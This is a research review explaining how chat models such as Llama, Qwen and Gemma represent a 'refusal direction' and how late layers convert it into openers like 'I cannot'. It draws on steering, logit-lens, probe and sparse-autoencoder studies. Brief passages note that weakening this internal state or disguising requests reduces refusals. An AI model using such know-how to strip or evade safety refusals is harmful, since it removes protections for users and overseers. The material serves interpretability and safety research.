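# How Late Layers Turn the Refusal Direction into Refusal Phrases

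## How a refusal signal inside a chat model becomes words

Chat models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma are language models that their developers have trained further to hold a conversation and turn down harmful requests. Most refusals begin with a refusal opener such as "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm sorry", whatever the request was about. Researchers have found that a signal builds up inside the model before the opener appears, and that raising the signal artificially can make a model refuse a harmless request, such as explaining how to make a smoothie. They know a good deal about the signal itself but less about how the later layers of the network turn a strong signal into a high score for a word like "I".

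### From a request to the first word of an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, uses the scores to pick one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. Chat models wrap the user's request in a template whose last few tokens mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. The model computes the first token of its answer at the last of these template tokens, a position called the answer onset. In models that write out their reasoning first, the answer onset comes after the reasoning.

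At each token position the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer holds an attention block and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. Qwen3-1.7B, the main subject of the experiments by Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, has 28 layers, a residual stream of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write the two additions as

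$$x_\ell^{\text{attn}} = x_\ell + a_\ell, \qquad x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell^{\text{attn}} + m_\ell,$$

where $x_\ell$ is the residual stream entering layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is the attention block's output and $m_\ell$ is the MLP block's. Because blocks only add, whatever an early layer contributes stays in the sum to the end, unless a later block adds something that cancels it.

Only attention blocks move information between token positions. Each attention block contains several heads. A head's score path (QK) determines which earlier tokens it attends to, and its value path (OV) determines what it copies from them. An MLP block works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a nonlinear step, so a change along one direction in its input can change its output along a quite different direction. Researchers say a block reads a direction if its output depends on how much of that direction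 its input contains, and writes a direction if its output adds to that direction.

After the last layer $L$, a final normalization $\phi$ rescales the residual stream to a standard size, and the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, turns it into scores:

$$z = W_U\,\phi(x_L).$$

These scores, called logits, measure how well the rescaled vector lines up with each token's row. The softmax function then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the results to get probabilities. So anything that makes "I" the likely first word, however early it begins, must make the rescaled vector line up better with the row for "I" than with the rows for other tokens.

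### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones and subtracted the average internal states:

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = \mu_i^{(\ell)} - \nu_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Here $\mu_i^{(\ell)}$ is the mean residual stream over the harmful requests at layer $\ell$ and token position $i$, and $\nu_i^{(\ell)}$ is the mean over the harmless ones. The candidate positions are those of the template tokens after the request. In each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, adding one such direction to the residual stream made the model refuse harmless requests. Refusal of harmful requests also depended on the direction being present.

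The addition experiment matters more than the subtraction because a difference in means, which can be computed at any layer, may separate the two groups of prompts very well even if the model doesn't use it. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found an example of this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They computed a direction at every layer from 484 prompts of each kind, then added the best candidates, one at a time, while the model processed 16 held-out harmless prompts. Adding the direction from layer 10 produced refusals on 15 of the 16, while adding the one from layer 8 produced none, even though it separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better. Sixteen prompts is a small sample, but the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

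Later work has complicated the idea of a single refusal direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in 2025 Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each mediate refusal. In the same year, Zhao and colleagues separated a harmfulness direction at the end of the request from a refusal direction in the template tokens that follow, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. "The refusal direction" is best understood as the vector the subtraction picks out, which may not be the only one that can mediate refusal.

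### Three stages

In the usual account, refusal has three stages. Early layers compute what the request is about and whether it is harmful. Middle layers write the result into the residual stream along the refusal direction. Late layers read that direction and produce refusal text if the signal is strong enough. *Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 series of experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat, gives an early version of this account, and *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* gives the full one.

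Decent evidence supports the middle stage. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan built pairs of instructions that differ in one word (assemble a bomb, assemble a table) and measured how much of the refusal direction the residual stream contained at each of the model's 18 layers. The amount was the same for both kinds of prompt up to layer 3. The gap then widened steadily until layer 12, after which the trend changed little. The refusal signal is therefore in place six layers before the model produces a word. This interval is longer in Llama-3.2-3B, where the direction from layer 10 of 28 worked best.

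The late layers combine the refusal signal with the topic of the request. In *Refusal mechanisms*, adding a refusal direction at one token position in layers 5 to 10 was enough to make Llama-2-7b-chat refuse a request for smoothie instructions. The reply began with "I cannot fulfill your request" and went on to decline help with "a smoothie or any other food or drink", although the added direction carried no information about smoothies. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a related case in Gemma-2-2b-it. Adding an internal feature for infectious disease at an early layer made the model refuse a harmless question about a laboratory experiment and cite a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding the refusal direction itself produced a refusal that referred more generally to safety and ethics. The opening phrase is the part of a refusal that depends least on the request, so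 it is the natural part to trace back through the network.

The same write-up calls the first and third stages poorly understood. Weng and colleagues have since added some detail. Across 18 pairs of base and chat models, they found that harmfulness was easier to decode from the outputs of attention blocks than of MLP blocks, especially in early layers, and that MLP blocks near the end made the largest additions to the scores of refusal words.

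### Two routes from the direction to the word

Suppose some amount of the refusal direction, $r$, enters the residual stream in a middle layer. It stays in the sum all the way to the unembedding, and on the way it also changes what the later blocks compute. If we treat the final normalization as division by a fixed number $\sigma$, the change in the logit of a token $v$ is roughly

$$\Delta z_v \approx \frac{1}{\sigma}\, w_v \cdot \Big( r + \sum_k \Delta b_k \Big),$$

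where $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding and $\Delta b_k$ is the change that $r$ causes in the output of later block $k$. The term $w_v \cdot r$ is the direct route. It needs no further computation: if $r$ happened to point along the row for "I", the unembedding alone would turn the signal into the word. The sum is the indirect route, in which later blocks read $r$ and write something else, and that something else raises the logit.

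Tan tested the direct route, the simpler explanation, on Gemma 2B by comparing the refusal direction with every row of the unembedding. The largest cosine similarity was about 0.06 in absolute value, where 1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular. Tan concluded that particular components must translate the direction into words. The indirect route appears to be concentrated in part of the network. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that about 10% of a model's internal connections, including attention value paths, are enough to reproduce the effect of an added refusal vector.

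How much the two routes differ depends on where one measures the direction. Just before the output, a model about to refuse already holds a vector that favours "I", the token it is about to produce. A difference in means from the last layers would pick up this vector, and adding it to a harmless prompt would show only that raising the score of "I" makes "I" more likely. Arditi and colleagues left directions from the last layers out of their search because those directions are too close to the unembedding directions.

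### Turning refusal into a number

Tracing these routes requires measuring refusal thousands of times, once for each block or layer under test. Generating and judging a full answer each time is slow, and a yes-or-no verdict can miss small changes that may matter. Nearly all the work therefore uses a refusal score computed from the logits at the start of the answer. Such a score is possible because refusals begin so uniformly, and it is a sensible measure because training concentrates much of the refusal behaviour in the first few response tokens.

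Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) illustrate that uniformity in *SDialog*, which presents a toolkit for building and inspecting dialogue systems. They averaged the first-token probabilities of Llama-3 8B Instruct over many requests. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless ones, the most likely first token was "Here", at only 0.26, with the rest of the probability spread over many other openings.

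The simplest scores use one or two tokens. Tan took the logit of "I" and subtracted the mean of all other logits. The result was about 25 on harmful instructions and about 18 on harmless ones. The second figure is high because "I" can begin any kind of sentence, so only the difference between the two figures reflects refusal. *Refusal mechanisms* used the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". The softmax total cancels in this subtraction, so the score equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. It cleanly separated 16 harmful from 16 harmless requests even though the refusals printed in the post mostly open with "I cannot", which shows that a score can track refusal without including the word the model actually produces.

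Weng and colleagues compare sets of tokens. With $\mathcal{R}$ for a list of refusal tokens and $\mathcal{C}$ for a list of compliance tokens, their score is

$$\log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t}.$$

This log-sum-exp form adds up the probabilities of the tokens in each list before comparing the lists, so it does not matter whether a model gives more probability to "I" or "Sorry". *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) uses the same form with lists fixed before any experiment. Its refusal tokens include "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately" and "As", and its compliance tokens include "Sure", "Here", "Certainly" and "To".

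Arditi and colleagues scored refusal without the compliance list, as the logarithm of the ratio between the total probability of the refusal tokens and that of all other tokens in the vocabulary. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, still uses this score. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security, and the most common first word of its non-refusals was "The", at 31.2%. The audio study's compliance list lacks "The", so on questions like these it would miss nearly a third of the non-refusals, which the whole-vocabulary score would include. Tan still preferred plain logits because they depend almost linearly on the residual stream, so a researcher can split a score into the contributions of individual blocks more cleanly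 than with log-odds against the whole vocabulary.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Several groups have checked how well an opener picks out refusals.

| Model | Opener | Refusals that begin with it | Other answers that begin with it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | "I" | 99.5% | 1.7% | Epifantsev and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | "I" or "As" | 94.4% | 0.8% | Epifantsev and colleagues |
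| Qwen2.5-Omni | "I'm" | 300 of 300 | 0 of 180 | *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | "I can't" | about 88% | not given | Habibi and colleagues |

The first three rows look close to perfect, but refusals were rare in the Qwen3-8B data, with 375 against almost 29,000 other answers. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.8%, only about 60% of the answers that began with "I" or "As" were refusals. The labels are also a problem, because Epifantsev and colleagues identified refusals by searching the answers for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", and an answer that contains "I cannot" is rather likely to start with "I".

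Habibi and colleagues tested the proxy more stringently by generating full answers to 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A language model and human reviewers labeled the answers under a rubric that also counted softer refusals, such as redirecting the user or declining only part of the request. The score was the log-probability that the answer begins with "I can't". That opening accounts for about 88% of the refusals, yet the score's AUROC was only 0.764 on a balanced sample. This means it ranked a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

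Averages match the model's behavior more closely. Over the harmful prompts in one test set of 5,000, the mean probability of "I can't" was 0.63, and the model refused 62.7% of the harmful prompts in the full collection. A refusal score is therefore more reliable for comparing groups of prompts than for predicting how a model will respond to a particular request. Most of the layer-by-layer and block-by-block studies use it to compare groups.

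The checks above all concern models running normally. When an experimenter changes the internal state, the refusal score can fail to match whether the model refuses. Tan copied the outputs of eight attention heads from runs on harmful instructions into runs on harmless ones, which restored about 70% of the difference in the refusal score, but the model refused only one of the three harmless instructions. Kazei found the same mismatch on a larger scale with the refusals a model gives when it does not know the answer. Pushing the internal state of Qwen3-1.7B along a suitable direction made most of its wrong answers open like refusals, but only about a third of those went on to refuse. Both Arditi and colleagues and Tan therefore treat full generated answers as the more accurate measure and the logit-based refusal score as a substitute that takes less compute.

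## Which words the refusal direction points to

The direct route works only if the refusal direction already points at refusal words. To test this, researchers multiply the direction by the unembedding and see which tokens score highest. The result depends on which layer the direction comes from. In a middle layer of Gemma 2B, the refusal direction doesn't line up with any token. In the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B, the ten highest-scoring tokens for a direction that predicts a different type of refusal are all forms of the model's usual refusal opener.

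### From a direction to a change in logits

Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length $\alpha$, pointing along a direction $\hat{r}$, just before the final normalization. The logit of token $v$ changes by about

$$\Delta z_v \approx \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\,\lVert w_v\rVert\cos\theta_v .$$

As before, $\sigma$ is the normalization's divisor and $w_v$ is the token's row of the unembedding. The double bars denote length, and $\theta_v$ is the angle between the row and $\hat{r}$. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output, so the vector makes "I" more likely only if it raises the logit of "I" more than the logits of its competitors.

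In an invented example, the added vector has length 10 after the division by $\sigma$, the row for "I" has length 1, and "I" starts with a probability of 0.1%. If the cosine is 0.6 and the other logits don't change, the logit of "I" rises by $10 \times 1 \times 0.6 = 6$. The odds of "I" then grow about 400-fold, and its probability rises to 29%. If the cosine is 0.06, the logit rises by 0.6 and the probability stays below 0.2%.

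Tan's refusal score differed by about 7 between harmful and harmless instructions. To produce that difference at a cosine of 0.06, the vector in the example would need a length of about 117. After the division, an entire residual stream with 2,048 coordinates has a length of only about 45.

The approximation treats $\sigma$ as fixed, but the added vector also changes the length of the residual stream. For the root-mean-square normalization in Qwen3, Kazei gives the exact result:

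$$\phi(x+\alpha\hat{r})=\frac{\sqrt{d}\;g\odot(x+\alpha\hat{r})}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+2\alpha\,x\cdot\hat{r}+\alpha^2}}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and $g$ is a learned gain that multiplies each coordinate separately. As $\alpha$ grows, the original state $x$ matters less, and the logits approach values that depend only on the direction. Researchers get these limiting values when they pass a direction through the final normalization and the unembedding. A list of decoded tokens therefore shows which tokens adding a very large multiple of the direction would favour, which may be far from what the direction contributes at its ordinary strength.

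### A middle-layer direction without words

Tan had a reason to take seriously the direct route, in which the unembedding turns the refusal direction straight into "I". When Tan set the amount of the refusal direction entering layer 10 of Gemma 2B to a series of values, the refusal score rose roughly in a straight line with it, as it would if the direct route were correct. Clear refusals appeared at a value of about 6. The value is about 4 on ordinary harmless instructions and 11 on harmful ones.

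The cosines are evidence against that explanation. The largest is about 0.06, which is small even compared with what chance would produce. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens. If the token rows pointed in random directions, an arbitrary vector would have a cosine above 0.06 with more than a thousand of them by chance. Real token rows are not random, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that a cosine of 0.06 means the direction points weakly to a word.

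Tan also checked whether the refusal direction affects the output through the final normalization. The unembedding hardly responds to some directions, which together form its near-null space. A vector in that space barely changes any token's raw score, but it lengthens the residual stream. The final normalization then shrinks everything else, which flattens the probabilities. About 10% of the refusal direction's length lay in the 20 directions to which the unembedding responds least. A random vector has the same share, as expected from $\sqrt{20/2048} \approx 0.10$. Even an unusual share would have explained only how sharp the probabilities are, because this mechanism scales all the logits together and does not pick out "I".

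These results come from one direction in one small model, but a similar test outside refusal had the same outcome. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) studies backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops and reconsiders a step. Adding a certain vector makes a model backtrack more, but the vector has no significant positive projection onto the tokens that signal backtracking.

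Some directions decode to readable words before the last layer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examines vectors that capture the effect of fine-tuning a model to behave safely. At many of the layers from 20 to 29, their top tokens included words related to caution, in English and other languages. Vectors from most of the other fine-tuning tasks were unreadable. But the caution words describe a theme, and refusals rarely begin with "caution", so even a readable direction can leave open how the model arrives at "I cannot".

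### The opener in the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B

Kazei applied the same readout at the end of the network and found the words that begin a refusal. These refusals come from a lack of knowledge, not from safety training, and Kazei did not test whether the two kinds of refusal share a direction. Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. The model declined to answer 147 and got 402 wrong. Every refusal concerned something after the model's training data ended, and nearly all began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023".

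Kazei trained a probe, a linear classifier, on the final normalized state at the answer onset to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer. It was correct 89.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for always guessing "wrong answer". Kazei then passed the direction formed by the probe's weights through the final normalization and the unembedding. The ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", including two Chinese equivalents. The eleventh was "there", which begins the model's second most common refusal. The opposite end of the direction had no recognizable vocabulary, as expected, because a wrong answer can begin with almost any name.

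Part of this result comes from where Kazei measured. Just before the output, the model's state already favours the next word, which is why Arditi and colleagues left the last layers out of their search. But a second direction from the same layer shows that the location does not explain the whole result.

That second direction is the plain difference in means between refusals and wrong answers, the same kind of subtraction that yields the usual refusal direction. Its cosine with the probe direction was only 0.46. "As" still came first among its decoded tokens, but none of the probe's other top-ten tokens appeared in its top ten, which mixed the opener with words about time such as "current", "currently" and "present". A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between two groups, and the questions that led to refusals were all about recent events. The probe instead approximates

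$$\Sigma^{-1}\left(\bar{h}_{\text{refusal}}-\bar{h}_{\text{wrong}}\right),$$

where each $\bar{h}$ is the average state of a group and $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary. Multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma$ plays down directions along which states vary widely and so separate individual questions poorly. The safety refusal direction is usually a plain difference in means, so some of it probably reflects what harmful requests are about and has little to do with refusing them.

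### Feature 2191 and two families of directions

Kazei then broke down the last-layer state with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an internal state as a weighted sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. Kazei's has 32,768 features and uses 50 of them to describe each state. Several features were more active on refusals than on wrong answers, and their decoded words suggested a hedging, official, polite or apologetic tone.

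Only one of them, feature 2191, decoded to the opener, again in the form of "as" and its Chinese equivalents. It was active on every refusal, at an average strength of 268, and on about half of the wrong answers. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals and decoded to words such as "Sorry" and "Oops", but none of those refusals contained an apology. In 60 attempts, pushing the model's state along the apology feature's direction never produced an answer that began with either word. So a feature can be active on nearly every refusal and decode to refusal-like words without causing the model to produce them.

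The autoencoder's developers trained it on the base model rather than the chat model, and it accounted for only about half of the variance in these states, so the labels for features other than 2191 are tentative. The evidence for 2191 is stronger because Kazei also pushed states along its direction, which produced the opener.

Kazei found one more direction without looking at which questions the model refused. Kazei started from wrong answers and adjusted a single vector until adding it made refusal openers as likely as possible. The final normalization and the unembedding stayed fixed. The resulting vector was closer to feature 2191 than to either direction computed from the two groups of answers.

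| Direction | How Kazei obtained it | Leading decoded tokens | Cosine with the optimized direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average refusal state minus average wrong-answer state | "as", then words about the present | 0.25 |
| Probe | Classifier separating refusals from wrong answers | forms of "as", then "there" | 0.22 |
| Feature 2191 | Sparse autoencoder trained on general text | forms of "as" | 0.64 |
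| Optimized direction | Vector adjusted to make openers likely | forms of "as" | 1 |

Kazei sorts the directions into two families. The data-side family contains the difference in means and several versions of the probe, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 between them. The output-side family contains feature 2191 and the optimized direction. Cosines between directions from different families are only 0.09 to 0.27, which is well above the chance level of 0.02 but still means the directions are more than 70 degrees apart.

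Vectors this far apart can still produce the same word because only the part of a vector that lines up with the opener's rows directly raises the opener's logit. The rest adds length and can favour other tokens, so a poorly aligned direction needs a larger push. With a push of 0.3 times the length of the state, the probe direction produced a refusal opener on 35% of held-out wrong answers, compared with 91% for feature 2191 and 100% for the optimized direction.

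### Vocabulary shared by knowledge and safety refusals

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four closely matched questions to compare the two kinds of refusal. One set might ask for a fictional character's phone number, which the model cannot know, and a neighbour's, which it should not give out. The two controls might ask for the numbers of the Library of Congress and the building's management office. Subtracting the controls removes much of the topic, so the resulting directions should contain less unrelated content than directions computed from unrelated prompts.

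The knowledge and safety directions were similar, with a cosine between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they were closest, in all six models tested (three chat models and a further-trained version of each). The researchers took the direction halfway between the two as the common component and read it through the unembedding at the last layer of their further-trained Llama-3-8B. It raised the scores of words such as "sorry", "regret" and "currently" and lowered those of "yes", "sure" and "certainly". The two kinds of refusal differed in the reason given. Words on the knowledge side included "Based" and "presently", while those on the safety side included "legal", "illegal" and "privacy".

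Son and colleagues kept only words of 3 to 18 letters to make the lists readable, which excludes "I" and "As", the most common openers in the models discussed so far. The lists show that the last-layer direction favours the general language of refusal over the language of agreement, but they cannot show whether it favours the token that usually begins a refusal. Because they come from the last layer, they may also partly reflect an opener the model has already selected.

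The contrast between the reasons also appeared late. Son and colleagues measured how far each kind of refusal moved the state along the part of the last-layer knowledge direction that safety refusals do not share. Both kinds stayed near zero through most of the network, then moved in opposite directions in the final layers. Using earlier layers as the reference gave the same late separation. They conclude that the model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The shared component is already large in the first half of the network, which fits this account. But they infer the order from geometry, and a signal present in an early layer may not determine whether the model refuses.

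The overlap makes Kazei's results more relevant to safety refusals, although Son and colleagues did not test Qwen3-1.7B. The general pattern of a readable opening token near the output seems most likely to carry over. The token itself differs, since Qwen3-1.7B starts with "As" when it lacks knowledge, while most safety refusals in this literature begin with "I".

### Directions that change how a model refuses

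Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) widened the comparison to 11 categories in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. These include harmful requests, incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular. Sampling noise does not explain the differences, since directions computed from separate prompts of the same category had cosines of about 0.96 or more.

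Adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B nonetheless made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The researchers added the directions at high strength, and differences between directions are hard to see when refusal rates are near 100%. In the other two models, the direction from incomplete requests was clearly weaker. It brought refusal of harmful prompts to 65% in Llama-3-8B and 50% in Qwen-7B, while nearly all the others exceeded 90%. "Nearly identical" is therefore a fair description of the effects in Gemma and of most categories in the other two models, but not all.

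The kind of refusal changed more. A language model sorted 25 replies per direction by their stated reason. The table shows the most common type and its share for four of the 11 directions.

| Direction computed from | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | Inability, 100% | Safety, 48% | Safety, 64% |
| Incomplete requests | Unclear request, 76% | Unclear request, 60% | No refusal, 60% |
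| Requests beyond the model's abilities | Inability, 100% | Unclear request, 40% | Inability, 84% |
| Requests for professional advice | Safety, 100% | Safety, 88% | Safety, 100% |

The link between direction and style is strong in Gemma and weaker in the other two models. In the sample replies that Joad and colleagues print, one direction leads to "I'm not sure what you mean", another to "I am not a lawyer" and a third to a statement that the model has no body. All 11 replies begin with "I", and the directions differ in what comes after it, which helps explain how quite different vectors can give similar refusal rates.

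Sparse autoencoder features may explain the overlap. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features ranked highly in every category. A larger number ranked highly in only one or a few, and these matched particular styles or subjects, such as brief replies of confusion or legal disclaimers. Directions rebuilt from each category's top refusal features had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. The 11 directions may therefore be different mixtures of partly shared features. What the features represent is less certain, because a language model labeled them and linked some shared features to harm in one dataset and to ability in another.

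An experiment that mostly preserved the decision to refuse supports the distinction between whether a model refuses and how it words the refusal. Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, gave Gemma-2-9B questions about itself that it already declined to answer, such as a request for its system prompt. They then added the difference between its activations on harmful and neutral prompts at layer 20. At twice its natural size, this vector raised the rate of words and phrases about danger and illegality from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random vectors of the same length gave 1.13 to 2.16. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but its refusals now mentioned harm where it had previously introduced itself as an AI assistant.

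The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect. Adding the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests raised phrases such as "language model" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the harmful-content direction carries information about vocabulary and that the self-reference direction mostly marks the type of question. Each test used only ten prompts, and the list of danger phrases included "I cannot provide", so some of the increase in danger phrases may come from more frequent use of standard refusal phrasing. The result also does not imply that the harmful-content direction lines up with the row for "harmful". Gemma-2-9B has more than 20 layers after the point where the direction was added, and those layers could convert a signal about the reason for refusing into suitable words.

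### Detecting harm and refusing in Sarvam-30B

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) measured the gap between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it. They mainly studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer model for English and Indian languages that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They computed a harm direction the way the refusal direction is usually computed, as a difference in means between harmful and harmless requests. To measure the change that accompanies refusal, they compared the model's states for refused and answered requests at the point where it gives its verdict.

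The two vectors were nearly perpendicular at every layer. The cosine was at most 0.10 in absolute value, and at layer 11 the figures for the six languages ranged from 0.04 to 0.15. The harm signal helped separate refused from answered requests, but only moderately and mainly in the middle layers. The length of the change that accompanies refusal grew steadily, from 2.2 at layer 4 to 13.7 at layer 11 and 81.7 at layer 18. This growth overstates how late the change happens, because the residual stream itself usually grows with depth and is exceptionally long at layer 18 of this model. The cosines are unaffected because they ignore length.

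Kompella and Mahajan also added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass and decoded the state there and at several later layers. At layer 10, the probability of refusal tokens rose more than fivefold, from about 0.2% to 1.3%. By layer 14 the increase was less than twofold, and at the output their probability was about a quarter of what it was without the addition. The middle-layer harm direction in this model therefore slightly favours refusal words when decoded at the layer where it is added, but this effect did not last through the remaining layers.

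These results agree with Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. However, Sarvam-30B writes out its reasoning before giving its verdict, so the harm direction and the refusal change come from different points in the text. The two could be more closely related in a model that answers immediately.

### Predicting a refusal and writing one

A direction predicts refusal if refused and answered requests differ along it, whether the difference reflects the topic, the detected harm, the tone or the next word. A direction near the output produces refusal words only if it raises the logit of a refusal's first token above those of other tokens. A direction in a middle layer can also do this indirectly, through its effect on later layers.

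Kazei compared how well a direction predicts refusals with how well it produces them, using two probes trained on nearly the same information. One probe used the last-layer state before the final normalization, and the other used the state after it. They predicted refusals with accuracies of 88.9% and 89.4% respectively, but their directions had a cosine of only 0.49. Despite their similar accuracy, at the same dose the direction from before the normalization turned 41% of held-out wrong answers into refusal openings, while the one from after it turned 92%.

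Near the output, a direction that makes the model produce the opening words of a refusal can also predict refusals well. The amount of feature 2191's direction in the state ranked a refusal above a wrong answer 89.5% of the time, close to the probe's 94.4%. This is expected, because a state with a large component along the direction that promotes "as" is about to produce "as". However, a direction from the same layer that predicts refusals well doesn't necessarily make the model produce those opening words, as the apology feature shows.

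Adding a direction measured in late layers may also fail to make a model refuse. In Sarvam-30B, adding the late refusal direction produced at most one refusal in five attempts. The harm direction, which is nearly perpendicular to it, made the model refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had otherwise answered, provided the researchers added it at every step of generation. Five attempts are too few to rule out a weak effect from the late refusal direction, but the harm direction clearly causes refusals even though it doesn't resemble the change it produces.

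Similarly, later blocks must supply the words for the middle-layer refusal direction in Gemma 2B. As a sign of this, *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports that parts of the attention heads' response to an added refusal vector decode to meaningful words even when the vector itself does not.

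## When refusal words appear as layers are read one by one

Decoding a direction shows which words that direction favours by itself. A model's internal state contains much more than one direction, so researchers have also decoded the whole state after each layer and looked for refusal words. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-2-7b-chat in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. At around layers 16 to 24 of 32, harmful requests decoded to words the researchers classed as negative emotions, and harmless requests to positive ones. Later layers turned these into the first words of the answer.

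### The logit lens

Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The researcher runs the model normally and saves the residual stream at one token position after every layer. The researcher then applies the final normalization and the unembedding to each saved state, as if it had come from the last layer. This gives a full set of logits for every layer, which the researcher can rank or convert into probabilities.

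Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, describe this as setting the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. The model itself computes

$$z = W_U\,\phi\Big(x_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)\Big),$$

while the lens computes

$$z^{(\ell)} = W_U\,\phi(x_\ell).$$

When "sorry" is the top token at layer 20, the model would produce "sorry" if every later layer added nothing. The lens decodes the running total, so it doesn't measure what each block added, unlike a method that splits the final logit by block.

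### Refusal vocabulary in the middle of Llama-2

Zhou and colleagues decoded the state at the last token of the prompt. The first few layers gave meaningless tokens. In the middle layers, harmless requests gave words similar to one another, as did harmful requests, and these words gradually changed into the opening of the answer.

The "emotion" labels describe whether a word suits an agreeing or a refusing response, whatever the request was about, so the name is misleading. The negative list contains "sorry", "cannot", "unable", "unfortunately" and "refuse", along with "illegal" and "dangerous". The positive list contains "Sure" and "certainly", but also "step" and the number 1, which often begins a list of instructions. In a layer that decodes to negative emotion, ordinary refusal words may therefore already score highly, and the later layers may mostly select a particular opening for the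 response.

The base model, before chat training, showed no such pattern. At the same depth, its activations decoded to words about format, such as "answer", for both harmful and harmless requests. Simple classifiers could still tell the two kinds of request apart with more than 95% accuracy from the early layers of both base and chat models. Zhou and colleagues conclude that chat training links this existing distinction to words of agreement and refusal.

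They also measured how uniform the decoded words were. For each harmful request, they took the five highest-scoring tokens at a given layer. They then found the five tokens that appeared most often across all $N$ requests, and averaged the share of requests in which each appeared:

$$C_\ell = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{t\in T_\ell}\frac{f_\ell(t)}{N}.$$

Here $T_\ell$ is the set of the five most frequent tokens, and $f_\ell(t)$ is the number of requests for which token $t$ was in the top five. A value of 1 would mean that every request had the same top five. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the value rose from 0.52 at layer 16 to 0.77 at layer 23. In Vicuna-7b, which answered more of the harmful requests, it fell from 0.27 to 0.12.

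Across seven chat models, higher average consistency correlated with fewer harmful answers (−0.52 for plain harmful requests and −0.81 for requests disguised to get past safety training). Seven models is a very small sample for a correlation, and the measure counts any repeated token, even those unrelated to refusal. Zhou and colleagues also found that disturbing the state at this depth weakened refusal. This is evidence that the state affects refusal, but it does not show that the part that decodes to "sorry" is responsible.

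### "Sorry" and "cannot" in Qwen2.5-7B

In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) mainly study refusal under high-temperature sampling, but they also followed individual words through the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, treating each layer's attention and MLP parts as one block. They applied the logit lens to 17 refusals of harmful requests, all beginning "I'm sorry, but I", at the positions that predict two of the words.

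One token was "sorry", the third in the answer. The other was the seventh, which the paper calls the boundary token because it begins the clause that refuses. It was "cannot", "can" (the first piece of "can't") or "don" (the first piece of "don't").

| Block | Answers with "sorry" in first place | Answers with the boundary token in first place |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| 22 | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 |
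| Final | 17 of 17 | 15 of 17 |

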